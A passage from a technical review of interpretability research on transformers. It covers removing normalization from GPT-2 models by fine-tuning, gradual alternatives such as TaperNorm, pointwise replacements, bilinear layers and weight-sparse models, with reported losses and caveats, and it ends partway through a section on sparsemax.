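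The better evidence for TensorLens is experimental. In BERT, Atad and colleagues masked up to 30% of the tokens, starting with those the method ranked highest, and measured how much the final hidden state changed. The best version of TensorLens scored 0.158, while every method that combines attention maps scored below 0.09. The results were less clear for models that predict the next token, such as Pythia-1B, where TensorLens came first or second. Atad and colleagues suggest that these models rely mostly on nearby text, which could make the test less informative.

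Another experiment tested whether the operator still works on new inputs. For relations such as a profession's usual workplace, the team averaged the operators from three examples in Pythia-1B and applied the averaged operator to new examples. On most relations, it reproduced the model's answer more often than an earlier method based on the Jacobian. On some, such as the typical age for an occupation, both methods were close to random guessing. This test is more informative than the exact match on the original prompt, because the prediction can't rely on constants recorded from the new input.

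## Removing normalization from trained models

A model with frozen scales matches the original on one prompt, but can become inaccurate when a researcher changes something. To remove normalization, researchers permanently replace each normalization scale in the model with a fixed number, then fine-tune the model (train it briefly on more text) until it predicts well again. They can then fold every normalization layer completely into the neighboring weights. Direct logit attribution now gives the exact direct effect, whereas it had an error of 49% in the original GPT-2 Small.

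Removing normalization gives all tokens in all texts the same scale at a given layer, whereas an analysis that freezes normalization keeps a separate scale for each token. Removal therefore changes the model's output immediately, and the weights have to adapt.

### The first removal, in GPT-2 Small

Heimersheim removed normalization from GPT-2 Small in 2024, when the only other language models without it were tiny. The plan was to replace the scale computed for each token with a constant, which was plausible because an ordinary token's scale varies little from text to text. Heimersheim measured each layer's average scale on 16 prompts from OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data, and fine-tuned the model on the same dataset while fixing the scales at these averages one after another. The first token of a prompt and the end-of-text tokens between documents have much larger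 scales, so they got a second constant, which Heimersheim removed near the end of fine-tuning.

The normalization layer before attention feeds the queries, keys and values. Heimersheim treated it as two layers, because fixing the scale for queries and keys disrupted the model less than fixing it for values. This gives GPT-2 Small 37 normalizations: 12 before the MLPs, 12 for queries and keys, 12 for values, and the final one. In the best run, Heimersheim fixed their scales between steps 200 and 1,040 and stopped training at step 1,200. Each step used about half a million tokens. A run of about 1,000 steps took two hours on one Nvidia A100 GPU.

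| GPT-2 Small | Loss on OpenWebText | Loss on The Pile | HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.095 | 2.856 | 29.6% |
| Fine-tuned control | 2.966 | 2.850 | 30.0% |
| Norm-free | 3.000 | 2.900 | 29.5% |

The norm-free model beats the original on OpenWebText, but only because fine-tuning adapted it to that dataset. The control is a fairer comparison because it had equivalent fine-tuning with its normalization in place. The norm-free model's loss is higher than the control's by 0.034 on OpenWebText and 0.050 on The Pile. Heimersheim estimates that an increase of 0.05 corresponds to shrinking the model from 117 million to 93 million parameters. HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how everyday situations continue, is of little use here because guessing among its four options gives 25% accuracy.

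### Why removing every layer at once fails

When Heimersheim fixed all the scales at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, and fine-tuning could not repair the model. Giving all 50,257 tokens the same probability would produce a loss of only 10.8, so the broken model was assigning high probability to wrong tokens.

Normalization corrects the length of the residual stream each time a component reads it. With a fixed scale, a component reads a stream twice as long as average at twice the usual length and usually writes a larger vector, so the next component reads an even longer stream. Attention scores grow faster because they multiply two streams. If both are twice as long as they should be, the score is four times too large, and the softmax then exponentiates it. If only one layer has a fixed scale, the next layer's normalization limits the error, and fine-tuning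 has to correct for only one change at a time.

An average scale fits the first token worst. In GPT-2 models, that token's residual stream vector can be almost ten times as long as the others, so the input to each component becomes almost ten times too large. The values are probably so sensitive because many heads use the first token as an attention sink, which carries its oversized value to every later position. An oversized MLP input, by comparison, affects only its own position at first. Heimersheim's end-of-text tokens needed their own constant only for the values, which fits this explanation.

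### The protocol for all four GPT-2 sizes

Baroni and colleagues, a team that included Heimersheim, extended the method to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They replace each LayerNorm with

$$\text{FakeLN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma_{\text{avg}}} + \beta$$

where $\sigma_{\text{avg}}$ is an average over tokens. They start with the normalization before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, and then do the same for queries and keys and for values. The final normalization goes last. The model trains for two to six steps between one removal and the next.

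| Model | MLP (steps) | Query-key (steps) | Value (steps) | Final (step) | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20–42 | 44–66 | 68–101 | 104 | 300 |
| Medium | 20–66 | 68–114 | 116–185 | 188 | 500 |
| Large | 30–170 | 174–314 | 318–528 | 534 | 600 |
| XL | 50–238 | 242–430 | 434–716 | 722 | 800 |

Heimersheim's method worked unchanged for Small and Medium, but in Large and XL the gradients exploded. The team made two changes.

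The first change was to set the constant using an exponential moving average, which weights recent batches most but retains some influence from older ones. Heimersheim had computed the averages before fine-tuning, so a value could be out of date by the time that layer's normalization was removed, and the mismatch caused large weight updates. Computing the average from the current batch also failed when the batch was small, presumably because an unusual batch gives an unrepresentative average. The moving average solved both problems.

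The second change is an auxiliary loss, an extra penalty during fine-tuning. With $\sigma_t$ for the scale at position $t$ just before the final normalization, it is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{aux}} = \lambda\;\operatorname{mean}_t\,(\sigma_t - \hat\sigma)^2$$

where $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale in the current batch, leaving out first tokens, end-of-text tokens and padding. The first token deviates most, so it incurs the largest penalty. As the scales even out, one constant comes to suit every position. This matters because the second constant for the first token had turned out to be a trap. When the team fixed a bug in how the older code applied it, removal went more smoothly, but withdrawing the constant at the end then almost always ruined the model. The weight $\lambda$ ranged from 0.1 for Small and Medium to 0.01 for XL.

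The procedure is still unstable. Gradients sometimes grew over several steps until training failed, most often while the team was removing the value normalizations, and sometimes a run failed in a single step. The team attributes both failures to a mismatch between the fixed scale and the real one. They often had to restart from a saved checkpoint, and the larger models needed a lot of tuning. The schedule could probably be shorter, since in some runs they removed the MLP or query-key normalizations from all layers at once. Only the value normalizations always needed gaps between removals.

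Fine-tuning used 0.3% to 1% as much data as the original training. XL has more than 12 times as many parameters as Small but needed less than three times as many steps. Computing time grew faster than the number of steps, from 1.5 GPU hours for Small to 26 for XL.

### Losses and the outliers in GPT-2 XL

The next table compares the norm-free models with controls fine-tuned for the same number of steps. For the second dataset, the team removed sequences from The Pile that contain tokens absent from OpenWebText.

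| Model | OpenWebText, control | OpenWebText, norm-free | Gap | Filtered Pile, control | Filtered Pile, norm-free | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

A gap of 0.065 means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average (geometric mean), and a gap of 0.017 means about 2% less. The gaps on the filtered Pile are smaller in the two larger models, but on OpenWebText the gap is the same in XL as in Medium, so the four models show no clear trend with size.

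On the unfiltered Pile, the norm-free XL model has an average loss of 130.2, compared with 2.5 for the control. Three of 10,000 sequences cause nearly all of the difference. The median loss and the range that covers 99.9% of the sequences are close to the original model's. In all three sequences, the high loss starts right after a line break, at a tab, a page-break character or another line break. These characters or their combinations did not occur in the fine-tuning data.

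One of the three is a file of program code, where the loss first exceeds 50 at a tab after a comment. It jumps to about 600,000 later, at the parentheses after "func init", and then stays mostly in the tens or hundreds of thousands. The original GPT-2 XL could not produce losses this large, because its final normalization limits the size of the logits. After folding, that layer outputs a vector of length 40, the square root of the model's 1,600 dimensions, so no logit can exceed 40 times the length of the token's row in the unembedding (apart from a constant bias). In a norm-free model, the logits grow with the residual stream, and nothing limits them on an unfamiliar input.

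The filtered figures therefore show how little normalization adds on text similar to the fine-tuning data. A norm-free model may be unreliable on other text, so a circuit researcher who works with code or unusual formatting should first check the model's loss on those prompts.

Longer fine-tuning does not seem to close the remaining loss gap. In Heimersheim's experiments with a constant learning rate, a norm-free model had an OpenWebText loss of 3.014 after 1,000 steps, 0.025 above its control. Another reached 3.010 after 2,450 steps, but its control, trained for 2,000 steps, had improved more, so the gap grew to 0.032. The comparison is imperfect because the longer run also removed normalization more slowly and left only about 400 steps of training afterward. Baroni and colleagues describe the gap as small but consistent. They suspect it comes from the missing normalization, the disabled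 confidence neurons, the removal procedure, or a combination of these.

### How the claim narrowed

Baroni and colleagues made their conclusion more modest with each version of the paper. In July 2025, they wrote that normalization "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In the workshop version that September, they claimed only that it is not essential at inference (when a trained model is in use) for comparable language modeling performance. The final version, presented at the ICLR conference in April 2026, limits this claim to "these models", and its title is now *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*.

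The narrower wording fits the evidence better because the experiments cover only one family of models, the largest of which is small by current standards. They also concern only inference, since every model was trained with normalization.

### Attribution patching did not improve

Nanda had blamed normalization for the poor accuracy of attribution patching on whole residual streams, so Baroni and colleagues tested that case. They used 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small has to choose the correct name from two. They varied the names, places and objects, and paired each prompt with versions that had the names in other orders. All prompts had the same number of tokens, with the names in the same positions. The team compared attribution patching with activation patching on the residual stream before each layer, using a normalized difference between the two names' logits as the metric.

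For each layer, they summed each model's absolute errors over all positions, then subtracted the norm-free model's total from the control's. A positive difference would mean that removing normalization helped. The difference averaged −0.026 across layers, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no improvement.

The control makes this a fairly clean test, because both models were fine-tuned and differ mainly in their normalization. A first-order estimate can fail even without normalization, because the softmax and the MLPs remain and replacing a whole stream changes their inputs substantially. The result does not prove that normalization causes no error in the original model. Fine-tuning could have made other parts of the network less linear, and with a fixed scale, doubling both streams quadruples the attention score, whereas normalization would have left it unchanged.

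### Shorter first tokens, but persistent attention sinks

In the original GPT-2 Medium and in the control, the length of the first token's residual stream vector jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at the attention block of layer 3. In the norm-free version, it stays between about 300 and 500 in every layer, close to the lengths at other positions. These figures come from 1,000 sequences of up to 512 tokens.

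The auxiliary loss encourages this change but is not the only cause, because the team saw the same change in runs without it. With a fixed scale, a first-token vector of length 3,600 would give every later component an oversized input, so training strongly favors shortening it. The change also fits Chen and colleagues' argument that massive activations grow because a long vector weakens the gradients passing back through normalization. Extra length no longer has that effect when the divisor is constant.

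Removing normalization left most attention sinks in place. In GPT-2 Medium, the share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token fell from 55.3% to 45.3%. This agrees with the experiments by Sun and colleagues, in which sinks remained after massive activations had shrunk. It also fits the finding that GPT-2's sink depends partly on a learned bias in the queries and on the position encoding, both of which remain when normalization is removed. Switching to a norm-free GPT-2 therefore eliminates the extreme vectors but leaves sinks in almost half of the heads.

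### Overconfidence and a misprinted calibration figure

The norm-free models are overconfident. In GPT-2 Medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 (equivalent to an even choice among about 17 tokens) to 2.53 (about 13 tokens).

Lower entropy is not a problem if the predictions are also better, so the team measured calibration error, the average difference between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy. The first version of their paper gives this error as 0.0019 for the original GPT-2 Medium, which must be a misprint for 0.019 because the confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. The norm-free model's error is 0.034, about 1.8 times as high. Using the misprinted figure would give a factor of 18.

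The effect is much weaker in GPT-2 XL, and part of it comes from fine-tuning.

| GPT-2 XL | Entropy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.396 | 0.022 |
| Control | 2.358 | 0.022 |
| Norm-free | 2.381 | 0.025 |

In XL, the control is more confident than the norm-free model but as well calibrated as the original, so removing normalization slightly worsened calibration without making the model more confident than ordinary fine-tuning did. Losing the confidence neurons does not fully explain the difference between the models either. When the team disabled the three strongest confidence neurons in the GPT-2 Small control, its entropy matched the norm-free model's, but their losses still differed by about 0.06.

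### TaperNorm, a gradual alternative

Heimersheim had briefly tried fading each normalization layer out and thought this might reduce the spikes in the loss. Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, developed a full method of this kind, called TaperNorm. For a model with RMSNorm, each layer computes

$$\text{TaperNorm}(h; g) = g\;\gamma\odot\frac{h}{r(h)} + (1-g)\;c\,\tilde\gamma\odot h, \qquad r(h) = \sqrt{\tfrac1d\lVert h\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

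The gate $g$ is a single number for the whole model. The layer is ordinary RMSNorm at $g=1$, and at $g=0$ it multiplies each coordinate by a constant, which researchers can fold into the next weight matrix. The gate stays at 1 during warm-up and then falls smoothly to 0. The version for LayerNorm also subtracts the mean and adds the bias $\beta$.

Suppose the typical scale is 1, so $c = 1$, and one token has a scale of 2. Normalization gives this token the standard length, while the fixed branch makes it twice as long. The layer's output is 1.1 times the standard length at $g = 0.9$, 1.5 times at $g = 0.5$, and 2 times only at the end, when $g = 0$. The weights can adapt along the way. This method also changes all the layers together, so the results below suggest that the earlier attempts to remove all the normalization at once failed because the change was sudden.

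At the end of the warm-up, the method sets $\tilde\gamma$ equal to $\gamma$ and chooses the $c$ that brings the two branches as close together as possible in squared error:

$$c = \frac{\mathbb E\left[\lVert\gamma\odot h\rVert^2 / r(h)\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\lVert\gamma\odot h\rVert^2\right]}$$

After that, $c$ is fixed, but $\tilde\gamma$ continues to train. The formula averages $1/r$ with weights proportional to squared length, which gives long vectors more influence. If all the gains are equal, 99 tokens have a scale of 1 and one has a scale of 10, then $c$ is 0.55. The 99 ordinary tokens would then enter the next component at about half their usual length. Training can correct this through $\tilde\gamma$, but massive activations could still give it a poor starting point. Kanavalau and colleagues list robustness to outliers as an open question.

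### Results on TinyStories and GPT-2

Kanavalau and colleagues trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. The models have eight layers and use RMSNorm, rotary position encoding and gated MLPs, as many current models do. Internal-Taper fades out the internal normalization layers but keeps the final one. All-Taper fades out the final one too, so the finished model has no normalization. Both versions include an extra loss on the length of the final residual stream. The reported losses are averages over six runs, except for one entry.

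| Parameters | Normal training | Internal-Taper | All-Taper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.154 | 2.185 (+1.5%) | 2.193 (+1.8%) |
| 3 million | 1.756 | 1.783 (+1.5%) | 1.787 (+1.8%) |
| 9 million | 1.462 | 1.484 (+1.5%) | 1.484 (+1.5%) |
| 30 million | 1.277 | 1.286 (+0.7%) | 1.287 (+0.8%) |

The team left out one of the six runs of the 9-million-parameter All-Taper model because that run's loss was unusually high. This suggests that All-Taper is the more fragile version, and the team also considers it so. In both versions, the gate reaches zero only at the end of training, so the models learned almost everything with some normalization still active.

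For GPT-2, the team reused Baroni and colleagues' fine-tuning settings and compared the results with the published models. The losses here were measured on OpenWebText.

| Model | Control | One layer at a time | Internal-Taper | All-Taper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

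All-Taper has a lower loss than layer-by-layer removal in Small and Large but a higher one in Medium and XL. In Large, its loss is also slightly lower than the control's. Normalization is unlikely to have raised the model's loss, so differences of this size probably reflect details of the training runs.

TaperNorm has a clearer advantage on the unfiltered Pile. Its XL models have losses of 2.53 with the final normalization and 2.65 without it, so a norm-free GPT-2 XL can avoid the loss of 130. Folding in the internal normalization layers also made the 30-million-parameter model generate text 15% to 18% faster on an Nvidia H100.

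In GPT-2 Small, Internal-Taper removes 24 of the 25 normalization layers, so normalization no longer affects the paths between components. Direct logit attribution is still approximate because the final normalization still applies a scale. Confidence neurons should still work, though the team did not test this. All-Taper also removes the final normalization, which makes attribution exact, but that layer matters for training.

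### How final normalization anchors the scale

Kanavalau and colleagues argue that the final normalization prevents the model from lowering its loss by simply making its final stream longer. Their first proposition considers a final vector $h$ that passes through normalization before the unembedding. For any differentiable loss $\ell$,

$$\nabla_h \ell \cdot h = 0$$

Making $h$ longer cannot lower the loss, apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, because the Jacobian of normalization cancels changes along $h$.

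The second proposition considers the same model without the final normalization. Let $z$ be the logits, $p$ the probabilities after the softmax and $y$ the correct token. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss of language models,

$$\nabla_h \ell \cdot h = \sum_i p_i z_i - z_y$$

The right-hand side is the average logit, weighted by the model's probabilities, minus the correct token's logit. If the correct token's logit exceeds every other logit by at least $m > 0$, the difference is at most $-(1-p_y)\,m$. This is negative, so a small training step makes $h$ longer.

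With two tokens and logits of 2 and 0, for example, the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.88, for a loss of 0.127. Doubling the length of $h$ turns the logits into 4 and 0 and cuts the loss to 0.018, although the model has learned nothing new about the text. The team calls this "logit chasing".

The proposition covers only tokens that the model already predicts correctly. When the model's top prediction is wrong, a longer vector can raise the loss. If the model's probabilities matched the real frequencies of the next tokens, these increases and decreases in loss would cancel on average, so the vector need not grow without limit. Final normalization stops the logits from growing through the length of the residual stream, but training can still enlarge them by increasing the gain $\gamma$ or the unembedding matrix.

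Logits did grow rapidly when the team removed the final normalization from the TinyStories models without replacing it. Gradient sizes throughout the network also fell into two groups, depending on whether a model still had its final normalization.

The remedy is a fixed-target loss on the scale of the final stream:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{scale}} = \lambda\;\operatorname{mean}_t\,\big(r(h_t) - s_{\text{target}}\big)^2$$

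The target is a moving average of the scale during warm-up, which the team then holds fixed. The gradient of this loss shortens vectors that are longer than the target and lengthens those that are shorter. With this loss, the logits of the All-Taper models grew far less, and most of the difference in gradients disappeared.

The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues looks similar, but its target is the average scale in the current batch. If all tokens have the same scale, the loss is zero, and it stays zero if every scale doubles, because the target doubles too. The loss therefore makes the scales more alike without fixing their overall size. This could be one reason Baroni and colleagues' models are overconfident, but Kanavalau and colleagues did not measure calibration, so it isn't clear whether a fixed target would help.

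### Attempts on newer models

There is little evidence from models newer than GPT-2. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to the Pythia models but ran out of time. Their conference slides list as an open question whether removal generalizes "beyond GPT-2 XL (and Pythia)", which suggests that they may have made progress with Pythia, but the slides give no losses for it. The TinyStories models have the parts of a modern transformer, but they have at most 30 million parameters and lost their normalization gradually during initial training, so results from them don't establish whether a large modern model could lose its normalization after training.

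Normalization is likely to be harder to remove from newer models. In GPT-2, the first token's vector is almost ten times as long as the others, but in Llama-3.1-8B it is up to 310 times as long, so a constant scale shared by all tokens would fit much worse. Gated MLPs add to the problem because they multiply two values computed from the residual stream. For large inputs, a vector ten times too long can produce an output about 100 times too large. Models such as Gemma 3 also normalize queries, keys and block outputs, so there are more normalization layers to remove. A gradual method looks better suited to these models than an abrupt one, but it would still have to reduce the massive activations before normalization is fully removed.

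### Whether findings transfer to the original model

A norm-free model is a different model from the original. A circuit found in it explains the fine-tuned network, but the original may do the same task in another way. Heimersheim acknowledged this objection from the start, though he was encouraged by other interpretability techniques that transfer between related models.

Similar losses are weak evidence of similar mechanisms, because two networks can make equally good predictions by different means. Some internal evidence also suggests similarity. Attribution patching gave similar results across the layers of the original, control and norm-free versions of GPT-2 Small, and the confidence neurons keep their typical weights. But those neurons no longer have any effect, so the same weights don't guarantee the same function. Removing normalization also changed the first token and the model's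 calibration.

The objection is therefore strongest for circuits that involve confidence, attention sinks or the first position. It is weaker for a circuit that selects one name over another, which depends mainly on where heads attend and what they copy. A finding about such a circuit still needs checking, which a researcher can do by ablating the same heads in the original model, with its normalization running, and in the fine-tuned control. If the ablations have the same effect in the original and the control but a different effect in the norm-free model, removing normalization probably changed the mechanism. If the control also differs from the original, fine-tuning alone may be responsible.

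Removing normalization through fine-tuning shows that a model can learn to predict almost as well without it, but not how much the original model uses it. GPT-2 Small breaks down if all its scales become constant without fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on hundreds of millions of tokens gives a model room to replace whatever normalization was doing. The confidence neurons are a case where the original model does use normalization. Heimersheim therefore goes too far in concluding, from the success of removal, that freezing the scale in ordinary circuit analysis probably hides little of importance.

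Heimersheim also argues that fully explaining a norm-free GPT-2 would be a major success even if the explanation did not carry over to other models, because no one has yet fully explained how any capable language model works. The norm-free model's slightly higher loss matters little for that purpose, since that model is itself the object of study.

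## Models built or rebuilt without the obstructing parts

Removing normalization from a trained model leaves the softmax and the MLPs' nonlinear activation functions in place. Researchers who train their own models can change those parts too. The designs range from slightly changing each normalization layer to replacing an attention head with a short program.

### Pointwise replacements for normalization

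The smallest change is to replace normalization with a function that acts on each coordinate separately. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, introduced Dynamic Tanh (DyT):

$$\text{DyT}(x) = \gamma \odot \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta$$

Each layer learns one number $\alpha$, which stays the same for all tokens and texts. The idea came from plotting trained LayerNorm layers' inputs against their outputs. The points for a single token lie on a straight line, because LayerNorm divides the whole vector by one number. Tokens with extreme values have flatter lines, and together the lines form an S-shaped curve much like tanh.

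DyT removes one of the interactions that make attribution difficult, because a write to one coordinate no longer affects the others. In the first worked example on normalization, the write $(0,4)$ lowered the first coordinate of the output by making the stream longer, which can't happen with DyT. But writes to the same coordinate still interact. If two components write 3 and 1 to one coordinate and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the output is $\tanh(2) = 0.964$. Removing only the first write lowers the output by 0.502 and removing only the second lowers it by 0.059, so the two effects add up to 0.561 rather than 0.964.

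These interactions are weak when $\alpha x$ is small. When $|\alpha x|$ is below 0.3, $\tanh(\alpha x)$ differs from $\alpha x$ by at most 3%. About 99% of the values in the LayerNorm plots lay on the nearly straight part of the curve, so a linear approximation might work for most coordinates of a DyT model, but it would fail for the extreme values.

Derivatives also take less computation in the pointwise form, because each output depends on only one input. *SCALAR* (2025), a benchmark for how sparse the interactions between learned features are, uses DyT for this reason. With LayerNorm, the Jacobian of a whole MLP block would have taken too much compute.

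There is good evidence that DyT works at large scale. Zhu and colleagues trained LLaMA models with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. Training loss was 0.01 higher than with RMSNorm in the two smaller models and the same in the two larger ones. Average scores on 15 benchmark tasks were identical. The models needed some tuning, including an extra learned multiplier after the embedding and smaller starting values of $\alpha$ in wider models.

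Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, searched for a better function and settled on Derf, which uses the error function erf, another S-shaped curve, and a learned shift $s$:

$$\text{Derf}(x) = \gamma \odot \text{erf}(\alpha x + s) + \beta$$

In a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, Derf matched LayerNorm's validation loss of 2.94 even though its loss on the training text was 0.022 higher, so it seems to generalize better. DyT's validation loss was 2.97.

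The search also tested how much nonlinearity training needs. Image models with a plain linear function failed to train, but clipping the function to the range from −1 to 1 was enough to match LayerNorm's accuracy of 82.3%. A clipped linear function would suit circuit analysis better than tanh or erf because it is exactly linear within its limits, though the accuracy result may not carry over to language models.

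Neither DyT nor Derf can be folded into the neighboring weights. Kanavalau and colleagues point out that both leave a nonlinear step in the finished model, whereas their own gradual method ends with a linear one. Pointwise functions also leave the softmax unchanged, and the model that Sun and colleagues trained with such a function still had attention sinks.

### Training with no normalization at all

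A few small language models have no normalization and no substitute for it. One is Noa Nabeshima's TinyModel, which has 4 layers and 44 million parameters. Nabeshima trained it on a version of the TinyStories dataset for interpretability research. It is available on PyPI and comes with sparse autoencoders and transcoders.

In such a model, direct logit attribution is exact. TinyModel's MLPs use ReLU, which passes positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If the attention weights are held fixed, the rest of the computation is linear as long as the same neurons stay active.

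In *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning for an hour*, Heimersheim describes training larger models without LayerNorm as very hard or impossible, and cites hearsay that it takes a low learning rate and great care. Zhu and colleagues had similar trouble with image models that used DyT, a tanh-based replacement for normalization. When they removed the tanh and kept only the learned multiplier, two models reached about 60% accuracy and then diverged.

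Zhu and colleagues also tested σReparam, which limits how much each weight matrix can stretch its input. Their two image classifiers reached 82.5% and 83.0% accuracy with σReparam, about the same as the 82.3% and 83.1% with LayerNorm. The constraint applies to the weights, which are constant after training, so reading the residual stream would be exactly linear. σReparam may therefore suit circuit analysis better than DyT, if it works equally well in large language models.

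### Bilinear MLPs

A bilinear MLP is a gated MLP without the nonlinear activation function, so it multiplies two linear projections of the residual stream elementwise. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) showed in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* that this structure lets researchers analyze the layer from its weights alone.

Let neuron $a$ read the input $x$ with the vectors $w_a$ and $v_a$, and let $p_a$ be how strongly it writes in an output direction $u$ that interests the researcher. The layer's output in that direction is

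$$\sum_a p_a\,(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x) = x^{\top} Q\, x, \qquad Q = \tfrac12\sum_a p_a\,(w_a v_a^{\top} + v_a w_a^{\top})$$

The matrix $Q$ is symmetric, so it has perpendicular eigenvectors $e_i$ with real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, and

$$x^{\top} Q\, x = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

This sum is exact for every input, unlike a frozen linear model, which is exact for only one prompt. The terms don't interact, and researchers can often drop those with small eigenvalues. If RMSNorm precedes the layer and its gain is folded into the weights, the normalization scale $\sigma$ divides both readings. This divides the whole sum by $\sigma^2$ and leaves the relative sizes of the terms unchanged.

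A single neuron that multiplies two coordinates shows how this works:

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac14(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac14(x_1-x_2)^2$$

If $x_1$ is 1 and $x_2$ is 0, the two terms cancel. If both are 1, the output is 1. The neuron therefore acts as an AND gate, with one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

Pearce and colleagues analyzed an output feature in layer 4 of a 6-layer bilinear transformer trained on TinyStories. The feature makes words such as "good" more likely when the current token is a negation such as "not" and the context would otherwise favor words such as "bad". Its matrix has two dominant eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors equally, so their effects cancel. When a negation feature is also present, the two features mainly activate the eigenvector with the positive eigenvalue. The contributions of these two eigenvectors alone had a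 correlation of 0.66 with the output feature's real activation.

The team chose this circuit because it was clear, but other features also had a simple structure. For most output features in three language models with up to 16 layers, an approximation using only two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the feature's real activation, counting only inputs on which the feature was active. The method still needs a set of meaningful output directions, which in deep models usually come from a sparse autoencoder. The eigenvectors must also be perpendicular to one another, which meaningful features may not be.

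In experiments by Pearce and colleagues, bilinear MLPs reached the same loss as gated ones for equal training time and a marginally higher loss for equal data. But deployed models still use gated MLPs, so, as *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) notes, obtaining a bilinear model means training a new one.

### Bilinear attention

The same idea can replace the softmax. A bilinear attention head computes two scores for each pair of positions, from two sets of queries and keys, and uses their product as the weight:

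$$A_{ij} = (q_i\cdot k_j)\,(q'_i\cdot k'_j)$$

Each token's weight no longer depends on the scores of other tokens, so a head can give every token a weight of zero. It should therefore not need an attention sink to write nothing.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Logan Riggs tested how much performance is lost by making the MLPs and attention bilinear. Riggs trained four language models with about 500 million parameters each, using either gated or bilinear MLPs and either softmax or bilinear attention. Changing the MLP made almost no difference. The model with both bilinear parts needed about 4% more data to reach a loss of 3.0.

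The 4% figure is rough. The bilinear attention models had about 10% more parameters, and Riggs estimates that their real performance is anywhere from 15% worse to 10% better. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 Small, the bilinear versions did much worse, possibly because the training setup had been tuned for softmax attention at that size. The models also kept RMSNorm and normalized their queries and keys, so some obstacles to exact analysis remained.

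A cleaner example is the language model in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026), which has two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs, and only one scalar normalization, before the unembedding. Apart from that normalization, each logit is a polynomial in the token embeddings. However, the model is tiny, with fewer than 3 million parameters, and exact polynomials can grow quickly with depth. Each bilinear MLP can double the degree, so ten in a row can give a polynomial of degree 1,024, with far too many terms to list.

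### Weight-sparse transformers

A different approach keeps the nonlinear parts but removes most of the connections between them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code at OpenAI. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron reads from and writes to just a few coordinates of the residual stream.

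Most of the obstructing parts are still there:

- RMSNorm remains. Folding in its gain leaves every zero weight at zero, whereas folding in the mean subtraction of LayerNorm would fill the zeros with small numbers.
- The softmax remains. Some models also have a learned attention sink in each head, which made the attention circuits cleaner at little cost in loss.
- The MLPs still use GELU, although the models also set three quarters of the activations to zero at each read, write and neuron.

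Gao and colleagues measured circuit size on 20 simple coding tasks, such as choosing the right closing quote. They replaced as many activations as possible with the activations' average values while keeping the model accurate on the task. The remaining circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

The quote circuit has only 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects any opening quote, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so the last token attends to the opening quote and copies its type.

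Another circuit depends on both the softmax and the attention sink. It closes a list with one bracket or two, depending on how deeply the list is nested. One head spreads its attention evenly and so computes the average number of opening brackets per token. A second head compares this average with its attention sink, attending to the sink in a flat list and switching to other tokens only when the average is high enough. Freezing the attention weights would hide both the counting and the decision.

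The researchers used this explanation to predict the model's mistakes. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, so a long nested list should look flat to the model. The model did fail on long lists, and similarly capable dense models failed in the same way.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, a follow-up from July 2026, reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

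The main drawback of weight-sparse models is that they need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues also had trouble scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones.

They also tried to explain an existing dense model by training a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps between the two residual streams. When they changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model and mapped that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other kind of quote. The vectors in the two streams had different lengths, so the researchers had to rescale the maps before using them on normalized activations. They describe these results as preliminary.

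### Replacing the softmax, GELU and LayerNorm together

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) changed all three kinds of nonlinear part in a model the size of GPT-2 Small. The aim was to prove statements about a circuit with a solver, a program that either finds a counterexample or shows that none exists. Solvers handle linear formulas with a limited number of cases well, but exponentials, square roots and products of unknown quantities are much harder.

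Sparsemax replaces the softmax. It subtracts a threshold $\tau$ from every score and sets negative results to zero:

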